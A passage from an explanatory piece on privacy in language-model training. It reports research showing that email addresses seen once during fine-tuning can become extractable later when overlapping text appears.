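Because of this fading, both Lesci and colleagues and Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text early in training. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) report results that give a reason for caution in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned language models on text containing email addresses, each of which appeared only once, and tried to extract the addresses at regular intervals. Some addresses that they could not extract soon after the model trained on them became extractable later. Others stopped being extractable and then became extractable again.

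These addresses usually became extractable because later training text contained overlapping fragments, such as another address with the same first name. When Borkar and colleagues removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, 167 of 177 such addresses did not become extractable. A model that shows no sign of having memorized an address at one checkpoint can therefore output it after further training, even if the address never appears in the data again.
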